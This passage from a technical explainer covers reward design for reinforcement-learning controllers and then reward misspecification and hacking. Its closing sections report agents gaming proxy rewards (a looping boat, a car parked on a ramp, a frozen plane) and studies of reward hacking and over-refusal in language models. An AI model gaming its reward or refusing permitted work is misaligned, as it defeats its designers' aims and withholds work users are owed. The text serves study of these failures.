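They conclude that if one irrecoverable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For a valve feeding a slow process, the designer might penalise a command that is bound to cause an excessive flow, rather than waiting to penalise the flow itself. This requires knowing which commands have that effect, which is often the difficult part.

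The second example is a satellite that controls its distance from a planet with a small thruster. It fails if the distance falls to 1 or reaches 15, and its target is to rest at 10. Each time step is one second, and the discount factor γ is 0.6. If the reward is 1 at rest on the target and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty for failure makes the best policy safe, because a satellite that can no longer avoid failure can't come to rest at the target and earn the reward.

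Massiani and colleagues then use an allowable-error band, rewarding the satellite for being within 1 unit of the target distance at any speed. The sufficient penalty rises to 111 because a satellite moving too fast to avoid breaking the limit can still collect reward as it passes through the band, and at γ = 0.6 a penalty ten steps away keeps only 0.6% of its weight. When they instead penalise high speed and thruster use, the sufficient penalty rises to 136 because staying safe now reduces the reward.

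Designers often add an error band or a movement penalty to help a controller learn. After adding either one to a reward that was already safe, they should check the limit penalty again.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof by Massiani and colleagues applies only to bounded rewards. The reciprocal reward is bounded by 1/λ when λ is above zero, so it meets this condition. The formula printed in the valve paper omits the absolute value, so it has no upper bound, and no finite penalty could make it safe in general.

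The time to failure also needs a bound, but in a smooth mathematical model it may not have one. An inverted pendulum that has tipped just past the point where its motor can still recover it starts to fall very slowly, and the fall takes longer the closer the pendulum is to that point. No single penalty is then large enough for every case. Massiani and colleagues argue that real systems do fail within a bounded time, and that the unbounded times come from the model.

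The controller must also start somewhere it can avoid failure, in a plant without random disturbances. With disturbances, Massiani and colleagues expect a similar result if some region remains safe under all of them. If no such region exists, every policy carries some risk, and they expect that penalising failure would make the controller worse at its task. (Setting a limit on how often violations may occur raises separate problems, which a later section covers.)

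In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it doesn't work as written. They look for a penalty that always favours actions whose chance of eventual failure is below some value p over actions whose chance is p or more. Their formula requires qγ^H to exceed p, where q is the smallest chance that one of the riskier actions leads to failure within H steps, but they also note that q can't exceed p. The difficulty arises because two actions with failure chances just below and just above p carry almost the same expected penalty, so a small difference in reward can always outweigh the difference in penalty.

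Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by asking only for the policy with the lowest chance of ending in an unsafe state. Their penalty, for tasks without discounting, is at least

$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

where D is the longest expected time to finish and K is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. The numerator limits how much reward one policy can gain over another. The expected penalty has to outweigh that gain, and it can differ between two policies by as little as K times the penalty. When the controller's choices barely affect safety, K is small and the penalty has to be very large.

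This value is sufficient, but it is not the exact boundary between safe and unsafe policies, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim. Suppose each move in their four-state example goes wrong with probability 0.4. If a move towards the goal goes wrong at the start, the agent lands in the unsafe state. If it goes wrong later, the agent stays where it is. The formula then gives a penalty of 10, while comparing the two possible policies directly gives about 2.7. The formula is still useful when that comparison isn't possible. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest returns that the critic predicts.

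All these results describe the best policy, which a neural network only approximates. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for an approximate policy. Lowering a network's predicted return for a dangerous state also changes its predictions for nearby safe states, whereas the proof treats these states separately.

Thomas and colleagues tested the rule by training controllers for four simulated robots, recalculating the penalty as training revealed the range of rewards. Each controller learned a model of its robot and used it to predict ten steps ahead. The controllers matched or outperformed several other methods designed for safety, with a fraction of the violations. Some violations still happened, as one would expect while the policy and the model are still being trained.

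### Penalties that stop a controller from acting

In theory, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm. In experiments, it can produce a controller that does nothing. A simple gamble shows how both can be true. Suppose an attempt at the task earns G if it succeeds, costs P if it breaks a limit, and that doing nothing earns zero. An attempt with a probability q of breaking the limit is worthwhile only if

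$$q < \frac{G}{G+P}$$

With G = 10 and P = 100, attempting the task is better than doing nothing only if q is below about 9%. With P = 1,000, q has to be below 1%. The proofs concern a controller that can do the task with no risk, so the size of P doesn't affect them. But for a controller early in training with a 30% chance of a violation, doing nothing is the better choice. If it then stops attempting the task, it never becomes skilled enough to benefit from attempting it.

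Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, observed this in a simulated robot arm pressing a button. They trained several policies at once to find different ways of doing the task. To test a badly tuned reward, they greatly increased the penalty for collisions. Policies trained with an existing method then avoided the button and ended with returns near zero.

Braun and colleagues' own method coped with the same penalties. It first searches over whole movements of the arm, without a neural network, and then uses the best ones as examples when training the policies. Their returns also fell under the raised penalties, but all the policies still pressed the button, and they earned much more than the ones that kept away. Doing nothing was therefore *not* the best policy under the reward. The ordinary training had failed to find a better one. (The method also changes other parts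 of training, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.)

A policy can learn to avoid its task even when the penalty isn't excessive. Braun and colleagues kept the normal collision penalty and added random noise to the policy's weights to encourage exploration. The noise caused frequent collisions with the button's box, and the final policies tended to leave the button alone.

Penalties on movement can have the same effect as penalties for breaking a limit. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that robots learned to stand still when the penalties for motion were high, because standing was already a good local optimum. To prevent this, the designers kept those penalties low at first and increased them during training, while leaving the penalty for missing the commanded speed at full strength. The robots learned to walk first and to walk efficiently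 afterwards. The designers fixed the termination penalty at 1 and tuned the other terms relative to it, since multiplying every term by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

Sometimes, though, doing nothing earns the most reward. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give an agent 1 point for reaching a goal in a small grid and penalise it for side effects, measured by how much an action changes its ability to pursue other, randomly chosen goals. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue anything, so it incurs the full penalty. If w is the weight on the penalty, finishing earns 1 − w. When w was above 1, the agent never finished the task, and better training could not have changed that.

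If a controller learns to stay motionless, the designer can find out why by checking what reward a competent performance would earn. If a hand-written controller or a recorded run scores higher than doing nothing under the same reward, training has failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the penalty is too large for the task. When neither is available, Turner and colleagues' experience suggests starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent begins to act. Stopping there reduces the risk of choosing a penalty that is too weak, but if the task is hard to learn, the chosen penalty could be well below the largest one under which a skilled controller would still act.

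## Steep rewards and failures of training

A controller can behave badly for two reasons that need different fixes. The best policy under the reward may be bad, in which case better training only makes the bad behaviour more likely. Or the best policy may be good but training may have missed it, in which case a new reward formula might not help. Comparing returns, as suggested above for a controller that has learned to stay motionless, can help to distinguish these causes for any bad behaviour.

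### Comparing the learner with a better controller

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) calls this comparison the Optimization Verification test. His example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands less smoothly and safely than a human pilot. The engineer scores both flights with the reward function used in training. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the reward function ranks the two flights correctly, and the learning algorithm has failed to find a flight that good. If the pilot's flight scores the same or lower, the reward function is at fault. The pilot only has to fly better than the learned controller, not as well as possible.

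For a valve or a tank, an engineer can use a well-tuned PID controller in place of the pilot. The PID and learned controllers need the same setpoints, starting levels and noise. The engineer should also compare discounted returns, because the learner maximises those. Suppose a learned valve controller reaches an error of 0.05 at once and stays there, while the PID controller has an error of 10 for 50 steps and then exactly zero. With λ = 0.01 and episodes of 150 steps, the PID controller has the higher undiscounted total, about 10,000 against 2,500. But at γ = 0.9, its discounted return is about 6, against 167 for the learned controller. An engineer who compared the undiscounted totals would wrongly conclude that training had failed.

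Random variation between training runs matters when the returns are close, as in the driving experiment where the learner's cost was only 1.3% above the optimiser's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about the reward or the algorithm.

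The reward can be flawed even when the PID controller clearly outscores the learned controller, because an untried policy could score higher than both and still be bad. Suppose the PID controller holds a steady error of 1, for a return of 9.9, and the learned controller is stuck at an error of 10, for a return of 1. Training has failed, since the PID controller's policy was better. But an error that sweeps between +1 and −1, as in the earlier example, gives a return of roughly 46, so better training could produce an oscillating valve if the plant can't hold a smaller steady error.

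### When no better controller is available

Sometimes the designer can calculate the reward a good policy would receive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Radiative Heat Transfer Optimization Problems* (2024) does this for a problem whose best state was already known. The best policy would receive 0.28 × 10⁵ on each of 57 steps and unknown rewards on 7 others. Even if those 7 rewards were all the worst possible, −1.37 × 10⁵, the undiscounted total would be about 6.4 × 10⁵. The paper compares the best policy's rewards with the agent's and concludes that training had not found the best policy.

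Another reference is the best action sequence recorded during training. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares its return with the learned policy's average return. If the recorded sequence is much better, the learner found good behaviour but didn't learn to repeat it; if the two are close, it may never have found anything better. In Berseth's experiments, the best experience was 2 to 3 times better than the learned policy, and the gap widened with exploration bonuses or larger networks. The experiments used two algorithms other than DDPG.

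This comparison works best when the same actions always give the same result. With random starts, the highest-scoring episode may have been the easiest. A tank episode that begins inside the allowable-error band can score close to 1,000 even if the controller could not have reached the band from far away. The engineer should therefore compare episodes with the same setpoint and starting level.

Training can also fall short because the network can't represent a good policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) separates this problem from failed training in language models that receive 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The *optimization gap* is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one the model can represent. The *misspecification gap* is how far that best policy falls short of the ideal one, so "misspecification" here refers to the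 model, not the reward.

Dymetman's ideal model gives only correct outputs and keeps their original relative frequencies. In a toy example, a model trained with a heavy weight on the reward gave nearly the same output every time, even though it could represent this ideal. Starting from a solution found under a moderate weight substantially reduced the problem.

A control engineer can check whether the network is able to represent the better controller by training it to copy that controller directly. The tank and valve agents observe both the error and the accumulated error, so their networks should be able to copy a PI controller closely. If the copy earns a high return and the reinforcement learner does not, the network can represent a good controller, but reinforcement learning failed to find one.

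### Fitting a sharp peak

With λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, holding zero error forever returns 1,000, holding an error of 1 returns 9.9, and holding an error of 100 returns 0.1. The critic has to represent this whole range with one set of weights. It learns by reducing the average squared difference between its estimates Q and their targets y:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - Q(s_i,a_i)\right)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q(s_i',a_i')$$

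Here s and a are the state and the command, r is the reward, and the primes mark the next step.

The valve study used batches of 64 stored steps. Suppose one step in a batch has a target of 1,000 and the other 63 have a target of 1. If the critic's estimate for the high-value step is 10% too low, that step adds 10,000 to the sum of squared errors. If its estimates for the other steps are all double their targets, those steps add only 63 in total. The update therefore mostly corrects the high-value step, even though the other estimates are proportionally much worse. A critic that couldn't distinguish the steps would settle on the average target, 16.6, which is far too high for 63 of them and far too low for the other.

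Steps near the peak are also rare early in training. If the stored errors are spread evenly between −10 and 10, only one step in a thousand lies within 0.01 of zero, and about one batch in 16 contains such a step. Most updates fit the low values around the peak, and an occasional update makes a large correction. Because the same weights produce all the estimates, this correction also changes the estimates for other states.

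The shape becomes broader as the policy improves. A controller that can reach zero error in ten steps already has a return of about 350, so the critic no longer has to fit an isolated spike. But the differences between commands can then be small compared with the estimates themselves. Take an idealised plant where one command sets the next error and the controller can remove any error on the following step:

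| Error after the command | Return from the command |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 909 |
| 1 | 901 |
| 10 | 900.1 |

A critic accurate to within 1% could distinguish a perfect command from one that misses by 0.1, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a miss of 1 from a miss of 10. On a slow plant, a large error lasts longer and so lowers the return more, which makes bad commands easier to recognise.

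Training moves each of the actor's commands in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so the actor depends on the critic's slope. The squared loss, however, corrects the critic's values, not its slopes. If smoothing shifts the estimated peak to an error of 0.05, the slope between 0 and 0.05 has the wrong sign, and the actor moves the plant away from the setpoint to a point where the reward is 16.7 instead of 100. The result could be a steady offset, even though the reward is highest at zero error. This is a prediction based on the training procedure, and nobody has shown that it happened with the valve's critic.

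### Fitting a cliff at a limit

A penalty with termination makes the return drop suddenly at the limit. If the valve's setpoint lies right beside the upper flow limit, a command just within the limit could return 1,000, while one just over it returns −100. A neural-network critic trained on a limited number of steps tends to smooth this drop into a ramp. If the ramp is centred on the limit, the critic's estimate there is 450, so it ranks a slight violation above a safe policy that holds an error of 0.1 and returns 90.9. The ramp also lowers the estimates on the safe side, which could make the controller stay further from the limit than necessary.

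Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem and tried raising the penalty gradually during training. When there are several limits, they first combine the violations into one number:

$$\text{KS} = g_{\max} + \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\sum_i e^{\rho\,(g_i-g_{\max})}$$

Each gᵢ is the amount by which the plant exceeds limit i, and is negative inside the limit. The result is a smooth approximation of the largest gᵢ. With four limits and ρ = 50, as in the vehicle test, it is at most 0.028 above the true maximum, so the penalty can begin slightly inside a limit.

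The penalty is μ × KS whenever KS is positive. Training starts with a small μ, so the critic first learns a gentle slope. Each time the critic's loss falls below a set fraction of its highest value, the software multiplies μ by a constant, which makes the slope steeper, until μ reaches its final value.

Yoo and colleagues first tested the idea on a network that only had to learn a curve of one variable, with limits at −5 and 5. They compared a fixed penalty of 50 for any violation, a linear penalty of 50 per unit of violation, and a dynamic penalty whose slope doubled repeatedly from 0.1 to 50. In each of 500 episodes, they added 20 random points between −10 and 10 to the memory.

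Between the limits, the curve varies only from about 1.1 to 1.9, while the linear penalty reaches 250 at the ends of the range. Errors outside the limits can therefore dominate the loss. With the fixed penalty, the network fitted the boundary badly, which also biased its estimates inside the limits. The linear penalty caused a similar bias during training. The dynamic penalty gave the lowest final loss, although it ended with the same slope as the linear penalty.

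Yoo and colleagues ran their second test on a simulated vehicle with limits on its position, speed and acceleration. The controller had to keep the vehicle close to position zero without accelerating much. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no separate actor and picks the command with the best estimated value from a list. They trained 100 agents with each penalty, for 2,000 episodes of 20 one-minute steps. The fixed penalty was 20, the linear slope was 20, and the dynamic slope rose from 0.05 to 20, doubling each time the loss fell below 30% of its maximum.

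| Result | Fixed | Linear | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that stayed within the limits | 82 | 62 | 93 |
| Agents that also achieved a low cost | 42 | 48 | 83 |
| Average cost of those low-cost agents | 3.56 | 3.49 | 3.36 |
| Average violation by agents that broke limits | 0.948 | 2.051 | 0.137 |

The most informative comparison is between the linear and dynamic penalties, which end with the same slope and therefore have the same best policy. The rise from 48 successful agents with the linear penalty to 83 with the dynamic one therefore comes from training, not from a better objective. The dynamic penalty was not faster at first. After 1,000 episodes, 10 agents trained with it had found a successful policy, compared with 14 trained with the fixed linear penalty.

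The result comes from one simple task, and Yoo and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller fixed slope would have worked as well. The test also used DQN, which has no actor, so it doesn't directly show whether wrong slopes mislead a DDPG actor.

Raising a penalty gradually is risky when a violation ends the episode. If the tank's penalty for overflowing started at 5, a controller that hadn't found the band would score higher by overflowing at once, and could learn to do so before the penalty became large. Unless the rewards of stored steps are recalculated each time the penalty rises, the critic also trains on a mixture of old and new penalties.

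### Scaling rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the returns doesn't change. The best policy therefore stays the same for an algorithm that maximises only the return, such as DDPG. Any consistent difference between controllers trained with different reward scales must come from the training process.

Some algorithms add other terms to the objective, such as a penalty when Dymetman's language models move away from the original model. Multiplying the reward by 10, but not this penalty, has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's weight by 10.

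Henderson and colleagues tested different reward multipliers with DDPG and found that the effect could be large but was inconsistent across tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, learning failed with multipliers below 0.01. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a similar size, changed how the multiplier affected the results. Henderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect comes from training deep networks by gradients. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found no improvement from rescaling DDPG's rewards on HalfCheetah or on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Smaller rewards are therefore worth trying, but they don't reliably help.

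Siraskar reports inefficient learning in valve trials with reward scales near 100 and relates it to Henderson and colleagues' results with a scale of 100. But Henderson and colleagues multiplied a benchmark's existing rewards by 100, while Siraskar's figure seems to be the size of the rewards themselves. Siraskar also didn't vary the scale while keeping everything else fixed, so the trials don't show that scale caused the inefficient learning.

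Siraskar attributes the failure to saturation, which is plausible for this network. The actor ends in a hyperbolic tangent that limits the command to between −1 and 1. If large updates push the input of that function to 3, the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01. Later corrections then have little effect, and the command can stay near its extreme.

Scaling a reciprocal-error reward can't make its peak less sharp. Multiplying the reward by 0.01 changes the range of returns from 0.1–1,000 to 0.001–10, but the largest return is still 10,000 times the smallest.

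### Clipping and normalising

Siraskar also mentions clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 as a remedy. Unlike scaling, clipping changes the objective. With λ = 0.01, the reciprocal reward is at least 1 whenever |e| is 0.99 or less, so clipping gives every error in that range a reward of 1, and the controller no longer gains anything by reducing an error of 0.9. The clipped reward is an allowable-error band with a slope outside it. Clipping also turns the penalty of −100 into 0, which leaves only the loss of future rewards to discourage a violation.

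Clipping the tank's rewards to between −1 and 1 would make the penalty for an overflow no larger than the penalty for one ordinary step outside the band. At γ = 0.99, a controller that could overflow the tank immediately would then get a higher return by doing so than by taking 70 or more steps to reach the band. Under the original reward, heading for the band would always give the higher return.

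Some training software divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Once that estimate settles, the software is dividing by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting a running average is riskier when the controller can end the episode early, because it shifts every reward, as an alive bonus does.

Another option is to rescale the critic's targets and convert its outputs back to the original units. This leaves the objective unchanged. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2016 method by van Hasselt and colleagues that adjusts the scale during training, but they say the problem needs more research.

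### Estimates that no policy could earn

Training can go wrong even with a modest reward, as with the exploding water-tank critic described earlier. The accepted answer in *RL Water Tank example by MATLAB does not converge*, from 2025, calls this behaviour normal for the example and attributes it to random exploration, overestimation by the critic and the limits of function approximation. It recommends using the example's pretrained agent as a baseline. The answer gives no measurements, and neither the user nor the answerer tried another reward, so it is unclear whether the reward contributed.

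Overestimation can compound because the actor moves towards commands whose value the critic overestimates, and those estimates then enter the targets for earlier steps. If each step adds an error of 1 point, the total error can reach 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 points at γ = 0.99. If correcting one estimate upwards raises the next state's estimate by even more, the estimates can keep rising without limit.

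An engineer can detect this failure without a better controller to compare against. No policy for the tank can have a discounted return above 1,000 or below −101, so any estimate outside that range must be wrong. The software can also clip the critic's targets to this range. This doesn't change the best policy, because every true return already lies inside the range.

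## Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Running a better controller under the same reward can reveal a failure of training. To show that the reward itself is misspecified, an engineer needs a second measure, the *true reward*, which would account for everything the designer wants. The formula used in training is a *proxy* for the true reward.

The reward and the intended goal differed in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

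Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the specified reward while lowering performance on the intended task. It is easy to recognise in a burning boat without a formal definition, but harder to judge in a valve that ripples or a tank level that settles slightly low.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies two at a time. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

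$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

where J is the expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

The tank's band reward meets this definition if the true reward is −|e|. Switching from a steady error of 0.15 to one that alternates between 0 and 0.4, as in the earlier example, raises the proxy return but increases the average error to 0.2.

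Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom does not reverse the true order of any two of the eight possible choices of rooms. But it is also hackable if the robot can vary its choice from day to day. Cleaning only the attic every day earns an average of 1 point a day under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward.

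Their main theorem shows that this happens in general. Once random policies are included, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Random policies allow small changes to these frequencies in any direction. Except in these two cases, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

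Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't make the proxy unhackable. For a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, but the designer's proxy may not be unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. Even squared error counts as a hackable proxy for absolute error, because a steady error of 1.1 has a higher mean absolute error but a lower mean squared error than one alternating between 0 and 2. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety without measuring how likely hacking is or how much harm it would do.

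### Doing worse than an existing controller

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, π₀, such as an existing controller. A reasonable proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

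$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here R̃ is the proxy, R is the true reward, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations under the base policy. J is the return multiplied by 1−γ, so it is a weighted average of the reward per step. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation condition excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward.

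For the valve, the natural base policy is a PID controller. Suppose friction keeps its error spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, and the true reward is −|e|. With λ = 0.01, the reciprocal reward has a correlation of 0.985 with the true reward and averages 3.3 per step. If the error instead sweeps evenly between +1 and −1, the reciprocal reward averages 4.6 per step, but the average size of the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If training produced this sweep, it would count as reward hacking despite the almost perfect correlation. The correlation is calculated only from errors between 0.2 and 0.4, whereas the sweeping controller earns about two-thirds of its reward at errors below 0.2.

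Read literally, the definition also covers some failures of training. In the car-following experiment, the learner kept the gap less accurately than the numerical optimiser, which serves here as the base policy. But the learner also did slightly worse on the training reward, so it was not exploiting that reward. An engineer should therefore also check that the proxy return rose. Laidlaw and colleagues' term *hackable proxy* avoids this problem because it applies only when a policy optimal for the proxy does worse than the base policy.

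### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies proxy rewards by the designer's mistake. A "misweighted" proxy includes the right aims in the wrong proportions. An "ontological" proxy measures something else in place of the aim, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the relevant area or period, such as speed on highways but not on local streets.

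Most of the earlier examples can be sorted in this way:

| Part of the reward | Mistake | Why |
|---|---|---|
| λ in the reciprocal reward | Weights | Sets how much the last small error counts compared with larger ones |
| Penalty of 100 for breaking a limit | Weights | Can be smaller than what the controller gains, or avoids losing, by breaking the limit |
| Allowable-error band | Concept | Time inside the band stands in for good tracking |
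| Limits on level or flow only | Scope | The reward doesn't check the pump or the valve's movement |
| Level checked once per second | Scope | The level can leave the band and return between checks |

The three categories overlap. The valve reward ignores wear, which could be an error of scope, or of weights if the designer thinks of wear as having a weight of zero. But Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as a wrong concept, and by that logic the missing wear term is one too. The categories are therefore more useful for listing errors to check for than for diagnosing a particular error.

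An offset inside the error band shows that the reward captures the wrong concept only if the designer cared about the exact level and used the band for convenience. Otherwise, the band reward is the true reward. Neither the formula nor the controller's behaviour reveals which case applies.

Some other faults fit neither description. The missing absolute value in the valve formula is a writing or programming error. The robot arm's offset under the quadratic reward was largely a training failure. The incentive to overflow the tank when the time step is halved comes from the combination of penalty, discount factor and termination.

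### Nine proxies and larger networks

Pan and colleagues also tested whether more capable learners exploit these mistakes more. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks:

- In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, on a highway with a merging lane or a bottleneck.
- In the COVID task, the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
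- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river.
- In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

For each proxy, they varied the width and depth of the networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They kept the actor and critic the same size as each other, trained each policy on the proxy, and then scored it on the true reward.

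| Task | Mistake in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No |
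| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy had the wrong weights, in three of the four where it had the wrong concept, and in the single case where it had the wrong scope. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand, so these fractions don't show how often such mistakes cause harm elsewhere.

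In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, small networks let the self-driving car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose while the stopped car's commute got longer. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition and note that extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

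Two of the five falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse only because the true reward includes a political penalty for restrictions imposed before there are visible signs of infection. In the glucose task, larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but cost more. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would presumably choose the safer treatment, even though it has the lower "true" reward.

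The penalty on shooting in Riverraid was mostly harmless. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points in the game. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing the networks' size. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave smoothness too little weight first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered it. Finer control of acceleration in the traffic task and more testing in the COVID task also lowered the true reward, but the proxy return stayed about the same, so these results are weaker evidence that better optimisation of the proxy caused the drop.

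They measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in four cases and found it positive in all but the merging task with average speed as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found a positive correlation for average speed in the traffic task when simulated human drivers supplied the base policy. Whether a proxy looks sound can therefore depend on whose behaviour the engineer uses to test it.

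### The argument that stronger optimisation makes matters worse

Pan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking will become more pronounced as learners improve, unless designers take countermeasures. The argument can be broken into four premises:

1. The proxy and the true reward rank some policies differently.
2. Raising the proxy far enough leads to policies with a low true reward.
3. A stronger learner gets that far and a weaker one doesn't.
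4. Nothing stops the learner on the way.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a hand-written reward almost certainly ranks some policies differently from the true reward. The other premises hold only in some cases.

### When a higher proxy means a lower true reward

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in small artificial environments with randomly chosen rewards. They formed each proxy reward by blending the true reward with an unrelated one, then optimised the proxy with increasing strength. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure isn't an estimate of the risk for a designed controller, because it includes drops of any size and the proxies were random blends rather than an engineer's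 best attempt.

They explain this geometrically. Because the return is a sum of visit frequencies multiplied by rewards, each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid and each reward to a direction. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

For example, in a flat slice of this solid, moving up by 1 might raise the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.8, while moving right by 1 raises the true reward by 0.6 and doesn't change the proxy. Training first moves straight up, so both rewards rise. It then meets an edge that leans left and follows it, rising by 0.4 for every 1 it moves left. Each such step raises the proxy by 0.4 but changes the true reward by 0.32 − 0.6, or −0.28. If the edge had leaned right, both rewards would have kept rising.

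The edges represent what the plant allows. The reciprocal reward and −|e| lead to the same policy in the long run if the plant can hold its setpoint exactly, but they can lead to different policies if it can't, as in the sweeping example. Karwowski and colleagues also found that the drop was smaller for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

A policy that is optimal for an almost correct proxy reward can still perform terribly on the true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state worth 0 and leaves it with a small probability ε at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth M, and returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state.

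Suppose M is 20, ε is 0.01, and the designer rewards the intermediate state with 1 point to encourage progress. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns about 0.21 per step under the proxy. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so staying is the best policy under the proxy. Under the true reward, staying earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues note that designers often reward means as well as ends to speed up learning. The danger is greatest when the agent can stay in a state that is only a means but can reach the end only occasionally.

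### Whether stronger learners do more harm

The 2022 experiments used small networks, and later evidence from language models is mixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes hacking as getting worse as models become more capable. It attributes this to proxies that compress many aims into one score and therefore give very different behaviours the same reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size in a coding environment, which supports the direction of Pan and colleagues' result.

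*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers trained models of four sizes to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that encouraged refusal. The share of answers that a larger model judged to be hacking fell from 42.6% for the smallest model (2 billion parameters) to 18.3% for the largest (32 billion). Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked the answer reduced this share to 26.4%.

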